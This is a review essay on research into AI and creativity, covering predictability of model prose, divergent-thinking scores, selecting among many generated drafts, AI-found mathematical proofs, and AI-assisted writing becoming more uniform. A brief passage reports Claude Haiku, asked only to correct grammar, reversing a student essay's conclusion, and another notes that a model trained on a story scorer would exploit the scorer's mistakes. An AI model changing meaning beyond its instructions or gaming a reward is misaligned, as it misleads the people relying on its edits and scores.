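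However, the experiment tested prose far more than invention. The brief supplied the characters, events and mood of a real passage, so the model didn't have to find something worth writing about. Rondini and colleagues found a similar division in pictures, where the model did poorly until a person gave it an idea to draw. The human writers were also writing in someone else's voice, and a 450-word passage is little evidence of whether a model could keep a novel interesting.

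### Does surprise make prose better?

If predictable prose is dull, more surprising prose should be better. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared how surprising human and model sentences were, using stories from *The New Yorker* and writing workshops. Each of 28 models read a story up to a certain point and wrote the next sentence. The surprise score for a sentence was the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The human writers' sentences typically scored two to four times as high as the models' own.

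Part of that gap comes from the measurement itself, because the same probabilities generate and score the model's sentences. Suppose a model answers river, thief and glacier with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, while people answer thief 80% of the time, river 15% and glacier 5%. The two sets of answers are equally varied, but people favor a different word. Under the model's probabilities, the average surprise is 0.61 for the model's answers and 1.70 for people's, 2.8 times as high.

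Sui therefore relies more on a measure of how much the story so far raises the probability of the next sentence. By this measure, every model's sentences followed more predictably from the story than the human writers' sentences did. The gap was wider for fiction than for news or essays, and wider for *New Yorker* stories than for workshop ones. Scoring a model's text with the same model probably still makes that text look somewhat more predictable, though Sui also reports a check with a separate scoring model. Post-training widened the gap in surprise for most model families, but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small.

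The link to quality is much weaker. Sui scored the passages with a program trained on expert preferences and found a correlation between surprise and quality of 0.07 for human continuations and 0.11 for generated ones. The higher figure accounts for about 1% of the variation in quality, so a writer could learn almost nothing about how good a passage is from its probability. In roughly a third of the combinations of model and dataset, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprise, a possible "sweet spot". Sui calls the correlation strong in the conclusion, but the figures support only a weak, fairly consistent tendency.

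### Better than most people, rarely excellent

A model's average piece could be decent even if it never wrote an outstanding one. Psychologists' tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, can be used to compare whole ranges of scores. One such test, the Divergent Association Task, which Wenger and Kenett also used, requires listing ten unrelated nouns. Software scores the list by how far apart the words' embeddings are.

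*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Gemini Pro scored about the same as it. In a longer list of models released up to June 2025, several scored above the human average, but none scored above the average for the top half of people.

That last comparison sets a higher bar for the models than it seems to, because the researchers picked the top half of people by their scores on the test but didn't do the same with each model's answers. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore three quarters of people and still fall below that average. GPT-4's average score at its highest temperature setting was higher than the scores of 72% of people.

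In *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta asked 14 models in early 2025 for unusual uses for objects such as a brick or an umbrella, and an automatic scorer rated the originality of the answers. Every model's average score was higher than the average person's, between the 66th and 78th percentiles of a human sample. But only 3 of 1,061 responses, or 0.28%, reached the human top 10%. If the models' scores had been spread like people's, about 106 would have.

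Both results make sense if the models' scores vary much less than people's. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, a model whose average is at the 71st percentile of human scores would put 0.28% of its answers in the human top tenth if its scores were about a quarter as spread out as people's. It would beat most people most of the time but almost never excel. These results call for caution because the human sample had 151 people, a program did the scoring, and the models are now old.

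Newer models don't reliably score higher on the word test. Haase and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse on it in early 2025 than GPT-4 had in other researchers' tests in 2023. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 26,585 people. Larger models tended to score higher, but each increase in size brought a smaller gain, and the same happened when the models wrote film plots. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, so the relationship between size and score is uncertain for the largest models.

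Schapiro and colleagues tested 55 models, and GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but it put the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40. The most common word among Bellemare-Pepin's human participants was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of distinct words in 40 lists from 296 to 97.

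A simple program with no creativity, which keeps adding the word farthest from those already chosen, scored 94.1 on the test, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models. Still, models that did well on the test also tended to do well on three creative writing benchmarks, even after Schapiro and colleagues adjusted for general ability. But neither this test nor the three others they tried significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended requests would be.

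### Unusual ideas that people have and models miss

Models' answers may be typical because the models leave out bad ideas. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*. They collected people's college admissions essays, unusual uses for a brick or a knife, and solutions to an interpersonal problem. They then measured how far each response was from 120 GPT-5-mini responses to the same prompt.

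The score is high for a response that is far from the common clusters of ideas or falls between them. Uses for a brick tend to cluster around building things and weighing things down. Grinding a brick up to make dye is far from both clusters, and stacking bricks for a giant game of Jenga falls between them.

If the models were filtering out bad ideas, the human responses farthest from theirs should have been worse. Those responses were not clearly worse on any of nine outcomes, and they were better on five. An essay one standard deviation farther from the models' essays scored 0.33 standard deviations higher for creativity, and its author had slightly higher admissions test scores and college grades. Human raters judged unusual solutions to the interpersonal problem more original, but those solutions were no better in overall quality. Results were similar for a panel of 66 different models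 on the brick task.

Typical human answers weren't bad, and people whose answers differed more from what models produce were more original without a loss of quality. Unusualness hardly helped the models. When a generated response strayed from the common clusters, its automatic creativity score was about the same for essays, slightly higher for the interpersonal problem and slightly lower for unusual uses. Odd answers from people often reflect good ideas, but this may not be true of models, in which case making a model less typical won't by itself make it more creative.

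### One piece, the best piece and the whole collection

Whether typical work is worse can depend on whether we compare single pieces, the best pieces, or everything a source produces. Suppose one source writes only river poems, which readers always score 7 out of 10. Another writes about rivers, thieves and glaciers in the usual proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. Its river poems also score 7, its thief poems score 6, and its glacier poems score either 1 or 9 with equal probability.

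| | Always the river | The mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of one poem | 7 | 6.5 |
| Best score among 100 poems | 7 | 9 (with a probability of 99.4%) |
| Different ideas in the collection | 1 | 3 |

The first source is better for someone who wants a single poem for a birthday card. A prize jury or an anthology editor would prefer the second, since an anthology gains little from a second poem about a river, however good it is. Most reader studies test only the top row, where the typical answer often does well. That is how the finished Olmo assistants could win more than 97% of comparisons with their base model while their stories became more alike.

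The evidence for the middle row is thinner and less favourable to models, and it consists mainly of automatic scores on short tests like those of Haase and colleagues. On the bottom row, the studies with human baselines mostly favour people. Researchers have begun to measure the rows separately. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* cites 2025 work by Hou and colleagues in which doing well on quality, novelty or diversity didn't guarantee doing well on the other two.

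## Can human selection lift the result above the average?

A single generated story gives a reader some evidence of a model's typical output. But before a lot of work is published, someone generates ten or a hundred versions and discards most of them. Midjourney, an image generator, builds this selection into its interface by offering four pictures for each request. If the public sees only the selected versions, a model could be mediocre on average and still produce good published work.

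### The best of many draws

Suppose the quality of a source's works follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The expected quality is 0 for a single work chosen at random, 1.5 for the best of 10, 2.5 for the best of 100, and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. A work at 2.5 is better than 99.4% of what the source produces, so the gain from selection is large, although each tenfold increase in the number of works adds less than the one before.

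For any bell curve, the expected best draw equals the mean plus the spread times these same factors, so the spread matters more as the number of draws grows. The table compares a varied source with a polished one, whose works are better on average but more alike in quality.

| Number of draws | Varied source (mean 0, spread 1) | Polished source (mean 0.5, spread 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
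| 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.12 |

The polished source does better on a single draw, and the varied one does better with four or more. Post-training probably makes a model more like the polished source, since Olmo's finished assistants wrote stories that a judge preferred but that were more alike. If so, comparing single outputs would make the trained model look better than it is. But real quality may not follow a bell curve, and the estimates for 1,000 draws depend heavily on how common outstanding works are.

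### Poor judges and repeated draws

These figures hold only if the judge always recognises the best work. If the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.5, where 1 would be perfect, the expected gain halves. The expected gain from 100 draws is then 1.25, about what a perfect judge would get from six. If the correlation is 0.5 for both sources, the varied source needs 28 draws instead of four to overtake the polished one.

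The figures also assume independent draws. Suppose that 90% of the variance in quality comes from something all the answers to a prompt share, such as the same lighthouse plot, and only 10% differs from one answer to the next. Selection can work only on the part that differs, which has a spread of 0.32, so the best of 100 draws adds 0.8 instead of 2.5. Choosing among a hundred nearly identical stories therefore gains little, and prompts that produce more varied stories make selection much more useful.

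### Choosing poems and ideas

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested selection directly. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it wrote several continuations of each. Some participants saw the continuations the researchers had picked as best, while others saw ones picked at random. Each participant saw ten pairs, each with one human and one generated poem. One group tried to identify the human poem for a cash reward, and another said which poem they liked more.

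| Average number of pairs out of 10 | Generated poem taken at random | Generated poem picked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers identified the human poem | 6.55 | 5.37 |
| Readers preferred the human poem | 6.69 | 6.23 |

When the researchers picked the GPT-2 poems, readers did not identify the human poem significantly more often than chance. But readers' preference for the human poems, measured from an even split, shrank by only about a quarter. This would make sense if the researchers were mainly weeding out GPT-2's failures, since a poem without obvious nonsense can pass as human and still be less appealing than one by Angelou. The result is mainly of historical interest because current models write nonsense far less often.

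*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of how readers respond to Czech poems by AI and by people, describes a similar earlier experiment with haiku. Readers couldn't tell human haiku from generated ones, and they rated generated haiku with human intervention the most beautiful.

Studies of idea generation usually measure how good the best ideas are. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, a survey of this research, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) conclude that generated ideas are cheap to produce and often better than people's but more alike, and that the very best human ideas at least match the generated ones and often beat them. Haase and colleagues found that only 3 of 1,061 generated answers reached the human top tenth. At that rate, someone would need about 250 generated answers for an even chance of getting one that good, compared with answers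 from seven randomly chosen people. A model can write 250 answers in minutes, so the difficulty is finding the good one.

### More attempts on an art platform

Selection also happens outside the laboratory, whenever artists decide what to post. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, followed more than 50,000 users of a large art-sharing site, including about 5,800 who adopted image generators. They compared adopters with other users before and after adoption. Adopters posted about seven extra works in the first month and fifteen in the second. Six months after adoption, 3% of views of their work led to a favourite, up from 2%.

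Zhou and Lee then used embeddings to measure how much each work's subject matter differed from that of other works. The average novelty of adopters' subjects fell, but the novelty of their most unusual subjects rose, though the rise was only marginally significant. In visual style, both average and peak novelty fell.

Artists presumably kept back many pictures they didn't like, so average novelty fell even after some selection. They probably chose pictures for appeal rather than novelty, which would fit the rise in favourites. The larger number of attempts would be enough to explain the rise in peak novelty, because someone who makes many more pictures should sometimes produce a more novel one, even if each attempt is slightly more ordinary.

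The follow-up by Zhou and colleagues tested this with 31,076 artists over 27 months. They mapped the subjects of all the works and counted those at the outer edge of the map, which they call the idea frontier. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out, artists who used AI put more works on the frontier than matched artists who didn't. Over the whole period since Midjourney's release, their lead averaged 2.2%. When the researchers recalculated the frontier as if both groups had posted equally often, the AI users fell 2.1% behind. The tools made each work slightly less likely to reach the frontier, but AI users posted enough extra works to come out ahead. Beyond this increase in volume, the researchers found no sign that people and models together had better ideas.

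These differences are small, and the sample consists mostly of hobbyists. A subject can also be far from the others and still be worthless. Zhou and colleagues point out that a valuable combination, such as Picasso's use of African art, might fall well inside the frontier.

### One person in an AI writing chain

A person can do more than choose among finished works. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided writing a short story into six steps: planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo did each step. 333 people contributed to 427 story versions, and other people rated them for creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who wrote them.

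AI-only chains scored higher for creativity than human-only chains (5.10 against 4.35), but the human stories were far more varied (0.53 against 0.19 on an embedding scale). For example, two AI chains that began from the same prompt both featured a researcher who had lost a daughter and turned to a conscious AI as compensation.

The researchers then put people in one role and left the rest to AI. The table shows how varied the final stories were.

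| Role given to people | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

Reviewing comes closest to selection, because reviewers judge the text without changing it. Stories with human reviewers had the highest average creativity rating, 5.33, but were no more varied than those from the all-AI chains. Human revisers added the most variety, and their stories had the lowest creativity rating, 4.54, although the differences in creativity among the four mixed chains weren't statistically significant. Human planning gave the best compromise, because the human plan kept the stories varied while the AI's prose kept their ratings high.

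Each reviewer in this experiment saw only one draft, so the results don't show what a person could do with fifty to choose from. They do suggest that someone who wants varied stories should supply the idea rather than wait to comment on the AI's version. The results also call for caution because the model was old and the researchers ran it at a temperature of 0.5 with a fixed random seed, which narrowed its output. A rerun at a temperature of 1 with new seeds gave more varied stories, though still less varied than people's. The raters weren't experts, and general readers tend to favour easy prose.

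### Mathematics, where a program can check the work

Selection can work almost perfectly in mathematics because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The judge's correlation with correctness is then practically 1, and checking another thousand proofs takes very little extra effort.

This has changed quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. The company noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported new results on ten long-stalled problems, and the model had translated each argument into Lean. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions similar advances from Anthropic and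 Google.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say in the August announcement how many problems the model had tried without success. Ten solutions from ten attempts would mean something very different from ten from ten thousand.

That number is available for a larger release in October. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it made progress on about 9% of them. Unlike in the table of draws, the selection was mostly across different problems rather than among many attempts at the same one, but the public still saw only the successes.

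The typical attempt failed, so the average of all the model's attempts would look poor, but the successes are far above any average of existing work. Nobody had solved these problems, so the model had no existing solutions to average. The successes also contradict Cropley's argument, as presented in PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity*, that language models can't combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness. A correct proof of an open problem is both new and effective, and professional mathematicians had failed to find it.

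Taste still has a place in mathematics. People chose which problems were worth solving, and Lean can't distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one. Only about 45% of the papers came with checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

Fiction has no errors that can be checked the way a sign error in a calculation can. The general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better, so they can't all have been tracking the same quality closely. The experts agreed more, but at 250 words a minute, one editor would need more than eight working weeks to read a thousand stories of 5,000 words.

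An automatic scorer could do the reading instead, but it would have to learn what a good story is from people's ratings. A developer can use the proof checker Lean both to pick out correct proofs and to reward a model for finding them. Rewarding a model with a story scorer would train it to write stories that score well, including any that do so because of mistakes or preferences the scorer had picked up.

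### When everyone picks the same winner

Selection raises quality only by the judge's standards, and selecting by popular taste can bring back the sameness it was supposed to overcome. A hundred editors who each choose from a hundred drafts according to their own taste may make very different choices. But if they all use the same scorer, or all choose whatever gets the most clicks, their choices will be alike even if the drafts weren't. Raters' preference for the familiar makes this more likely.

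The effect grows when developers train new models on the chosen works. Midjourney users can enlarge any of the four pictures they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model generates works, people choose among them, the next model trains only on the chosen works, and the cycle repeats.

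They assume that people choose each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(*r*), where *r* is how much people like it. If there are many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of every work by exp(*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the formula for preference training again, although nobody trains the model on a reward. After *t* rounds, the result is the same as preference training with β = 1/*t*.

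Suppose people like river metaphors slightly more than thief or glacier metaphors, so that *r* is 0.5 for the river and 0 for the other two.

| Rounds of choosing and retraining | River | Thief | Glacier | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.01 |

As in preference training, the work the judges like most wins, whether or not it is typical. Fewer candidates slow the process, because choosing among four can make a given work at most four times as likely in one round.

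Ferbach and colleagues tested this on a model that makes small pictures of ten kinds of things, such as aeroplanes and animals. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When their simulated judge favoured aeroplanes, the model made almost nothing else after ten rounds. In another test, the judge favoured any picture that a classifier recognised with confidence, whatever it showed. The classifier was more confident about some kinds of things than others, and the mix became more and more uneven.

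The collapse did not happen when real pictures made up two thirds of the training data. The ten kinds stayed roughly equal, and the judge's scores still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the original data if the chosen works make up a small enough share of each training set. With four candidates per choice, that share must be below a quarter. The danger therefore depends on how much human work stays in the training data, and a web that still contains plenty of it is much safer than the closed loop.

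Something similar may happen when people build on one another's choices. Artbreeder is a website where users alter and combine generated images. Its daily "remix party" begins with one image, and anyone can remix any image entered so far. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analyses 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. Novelty rose for the first six to nine hours of a party and then fell, and later images drifted toward the site's dominant style. The share of close-up portraits of women grew by 3.3 percentage points, while the share of landscapes and architecture fell by 5.1 points.

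More unusual images got slightly more likes but no more remixes, and users preferred to build on simpler images. People can therefore admire different images from the ones they choose to build on, and only the latter shape the next round. But the shift in style was modest, and Youngblood and colleagues can't separate the effect of users' choices from the biases of the image models, which could produce the same drift on their own.

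### Who deserves the credit?

If a person picks one poem out of a thousand AI-generated ones, it isn't obvious whose poem it is. Photographers have long shot whole rolls of film to print one frame, and they get the credit for the picture. But they also decide where to stand and what to photograph.

Chiang estimates that a ten-thousand-word story contains about ten thousand choices. Picking one story out of a thousand is equivalent to about ten yes-or-no choices, because ten of them can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. By this rough comparison, selection can raise a work's expected quality by three standard deviations while adding only a tiny share of its choices. Someone who picks one of four pictures, remixes it and picks again, fifty times over, has made the equivalent of a hundred yes-or-no choices, and more if they also wrote the prompts.

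How much a choice contributes also depends on whether someone else would have chosen differently. Nobody credits the proof checker Lean for a theorem, because any correct checker would have accepted the same proof. An editor who finds a strange, good poem that others would have thrown away deserves more credit. Choosing among a hundred nearly identical stories deserves almost none, because any other pick would have been much the same.

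People are poor judges of their own creative contribution. In Li and colleagues' writing-chain experiment, participants' ratings of how much they had contributed creatively didn't differ significantly between roles. Those who had only reviewed an AI's draft felt about as creative as those who had written a draft themselves, though the reviewers' stories were hardly more varied than the AI's.

Published work divides the credit in different ways. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes a seven-month workshop in which experts gave a language model feedback on its poems without retraining it. Fifty humanities students and graduates then did no better than chance at telling its poems from those of well-known poets. A commercial publisher released a collection with the model as its author, even though the model depended on months of expert judgment. In mathematics, a model found the arguments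 for OpenAI's ten August results, and people prepared the manuscripts with its help. A fair account of either case would have to identify who posed the problem, who produced the work and who recognised that it was good, which a single name on the cover can't do.

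## Does writing with AI make people's work more alike?

Many people who write with AI ask a chatbot for an idea and write the piece themselves, or write a draft and have the chatbot polish it, rather than choosing among finished drafts. Some of the variety across their pieces therefore comes from them. Finding out whether AI reduced that variety requires comparing their work with that of people who wrote alone.

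Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, compared stories written with and without AI help. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated six stories each without knowing which writers had had help.

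Readers rated the stories 5.4% more novel when writers could get one idea from AI and 8.1% more novel when they could get five. Readers also found the stories better written and more enjoyable, though no funnier, when writers could get five ideas. Most of the gain went to writers with low scores on the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test the writers took beforehand, while high scorers did well with or without AI.

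The stories also became more alike. Each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, measured with embeddings on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. Both increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories.

Doshi and Hauser attribute this similarity to anchoring, because the assisted stories stayed close to the ideas GPT-4 had supplied. But if every writer had received a very different idea, anchoring would not have made the stories more alike. The repetition in models' unaided output is therefore probably part of the cause, and prompts that produce more varied ideas should help.

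### A gain for each writer and a loss for everyone

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. For example, a hundred writers might each write a story worth 6 unaided or 7 with AI. Each assisted story also makes readers a little more tired of the ideas in circulation, lowering the value of every story by 0.02. A writer who uses AI gains 1 and loses 0.02, so using it is the better choice whatever the others do. But if all hundred use it, each story is worth 7 − 2 = 5, less than the 6 it would be worth if nobody did.

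The experiment measured the gain from using AI but not how much readers would mind the stories being more alike. A similarity score doesn't show that, and each reader saw only six stories, probably too few to get tired of the sameness. The writers wouldn't have noticed a problem either, since they rated their own stories about the same in all three groups. *The convergence paradox* argues that sameness is a property of a set of texts, so it can increase while each author still feels distinctive.

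### What nineteen studies show together

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 measured effects from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average as 0.334 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece from the AI group would be more like its group than an unaided piece about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

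Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker for open-ended exercises like listing uses for a paperclip. This may be because people with a specific problem accept the chatbot's obvious suggestions more readily.

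The effect also appeared in essays and artworks from outside the laboratory, and in a few studies it persisted after people stopped using AI. Both results rest on few studies, so de Rooij and Biskjaer treat them as tentative. Their sample includes few studies of music or of systems other than text generators.

### When AI polishes a finished draft

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. Its evidence comes from rewriting experiments and trends over time, which differ in strength.

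In the experiments, three models rewrote 1,000 abstracts by computer scientists and 1,000 Reddit stories, all from before ChatGPT's release. The table shows how the variance of a writing complexity score across the texts changed for two of the prompts.

| Model | Abstracts, "rephrase" | Stories, "rephrase" | Abstracts, fix grammar | Stories, fix grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −16% | −18% | −24% |
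| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −31% | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | −51% | +23% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues summarise the reductions as 21–50%. The one increase and the smallest reduction for stories were not statistically significant. Because each rewritten text can be compared with its original, the experiment gives good evidence that rewriting itself narrows style. But the models are old, and the experiment rewrote every text, so it shows what would happen if everyone had AI rewrite every draft.

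The rewriting also removed clues about the writers. Software that predicts a writer's age group from their text scored 0.35 on the originals and 0.26 on the rewritten versions, where chance would give 0.24. Its errors tended toward mistaking Republicans for Democrats and younger writers for older ones.

The evidence on trends covers Reddit stories, local news articles from the Patch websites, and abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, starting in January 2018. In all three, the variance of the complexity score declined after ChatGPT's release. Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), describes a sharp drop when ChatGPT appeared, followed by a sustained effect. But the sharp drop occurred only in the local news, where Sourati and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI-written text and later variance. Because the drop came in the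 first weeks, before many reporters could have adopted ChatGPT, it may well have had another cause.

The other two series do show such a link, but the evidence for each has weaknesses. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, although they did so almost three times as fast afterward. For Reddit, the statistical model used 20 months of past values of each series to predict the next month, which left few months to test it on. The link means only that past AI use helped predict variance better than past variance did alone, and a third factor could have driven both AI use and variance. The trends are consistent with the experiments but would be weak evidence without them.

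### Essays that move in one direction

AI can make a set of texts more alike, and it can also shift the whole set in one direction. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of those 55 had it write much of the text.

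These heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people who had no AI to submit an essay that took no side. They also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, which would produce some of this difference even if the chatbot changed nobody's view.

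A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, with experts' comments and the students' own revisions, and had three newer models revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes that varied widely from essay to essay, while the models made larger changes that were much the same across essays, even when asked only to correct grammar. When asked for general revisions, the models used 40–60% fewer pronouns, which made the essays less personal.

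In one case, a student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. When Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it changed the conclusion to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting preserved meaning, with 87% of rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Both findings can be right, because reversing one clause hardly changes the embedding of a long text.

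The edited essays did not move toward the middle of what students had written. They moved to a region of the embedding plot that no student's essay occupied, and on self-driving cars they leaned in favour rather than toward neutrality. (The plot has only two dimensions, though the pattern recurred with other embedding models.)

This has an odd consequence for anyone tracking variety over time. Suppose AI help cuts the variance of a style score from 1 to 0.7 and also shifts the average by one standard deviation. The variance of all writing then depends on how many people use AI:

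| Share of texts written with AI | Variance of all texts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

At first, AI-assisted texts add a new style to the existing ones, so overall variety rises. Variety falls below its starting point only when most people have switched to writing with AI. An early rise in variety would therefore not be reassuring, and a small fall could be the start of a larger one.

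### Ways that variety survives

Whether AI makes people's writing more alike depends heavily on how they use it. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 28 of the 55 people with access to AI either wrote without its help or used it mainly for information and criticism. Their essays varied about as much as those of people without AI, and they felt just as much ownership of the style. Asking a chatbot what an argument has missed can help writers get beyond a first idea while still writing the sentences themselves.

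The effect also depends on the prompt. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5 mini improve 1,375 student essays under three prompts. The variance in the essays' cohesion fell by 70–78%, but they differed more in the range of perspectives they included. With more specific prompts, the essays also differed more in depth of argument than the originals did. Students took no part in the rewriting, so the study doesn't show what they would ask the AI to do.

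Writers may also avoid words that sound like AI. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" became less frequent in arXiv abstracts after researchers identified them in spring 2024 as typical of ChatGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found a similar decline in papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Eleven of 17 such words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but by 2026 seven of those had fallen below their pre-ChatGPT level.

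The CHI analysis attributes the decline of some AI-associated words to newer models, which no longer favour them, because writers avoiding AI's vocabulary would have dropped all of those words. This argument isn't decisive, since people would most likely avoid the words that newspapers had made fun of. Either way, "delve" was typical of one generation of models, so writing may be more alike at any one moment than over a decade.

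Competition could also limit sameness. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which people who use the same tool compete for an audience, and argues that markets that reward novelty will reduce homogeneity. In the example of the hundred writers, this would happen if overused ideas lowered the value of only the AI-assisted stories, while an unaided story was still worth 6. An assisted story would be worth 7 minus 0.02 for each assisted story, so writers would stop switching to AI once fifty had done so, because both kinds would then be worth 6. The dilemma is severe only where overused ideas make everyone's work less valuable, or where nobody rewards a fresh idea, as with most office emails.

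*The Variance Paradox* (2025) proposes that culture renews its own variety even as AI standardises work within each field, because the standard forms spread to other fields, where people combine them into something new. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurements, so it doesn't show whether or how often this happens.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by extending a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is

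−α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*),

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. With 1,000 learners, α = 6 and β = 1, skill rises by about 1.5 per generation. If AI reduces β to 0.7, skill falls by about 0.8 instead, because too few people stumble on improvements.

That result assumes that AI narrows the attempts without making skills easier to learn. If AI tutoring also cut α from 6 to 5, skill would still rise slightly, by about 0.2. So the prediction depends on both how much AI narrows the attempts and how much easier it makes skills to learn, and the studies of homogeneity measure only something like the first.

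### Feedback into later models

Texts that people write with AI end up on the web, where developers collect training data. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its data, so more uniform data would make the next model more uniform. *The convergence paradox* uses the usual name for this, model collapse. Unlike mode collapse, it happens over successive generations of models. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), on the Hakka language, cites experiments in which repeated training on generated text reduced the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings.

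As in the image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, much depends on how much human work remains in the training data. Suppose human writing has a variety of 1 and generated text has 70% of the variety of the data its model learned from. The table shows the variety of the training data after several generations, ignoring any difference in average style between the two.

| Generation | Half generated | Nine tenths generated | All generated |
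|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Variety falls toward zero only when no human text is left in the training data. Otherwise it settles at a lower level. A large share of some kinds of writing could already be AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis in which a detector classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for a major 2026 machine learning conference as AI-generated. But developers can choose what to train on, and text from before 2022 won't disappear.

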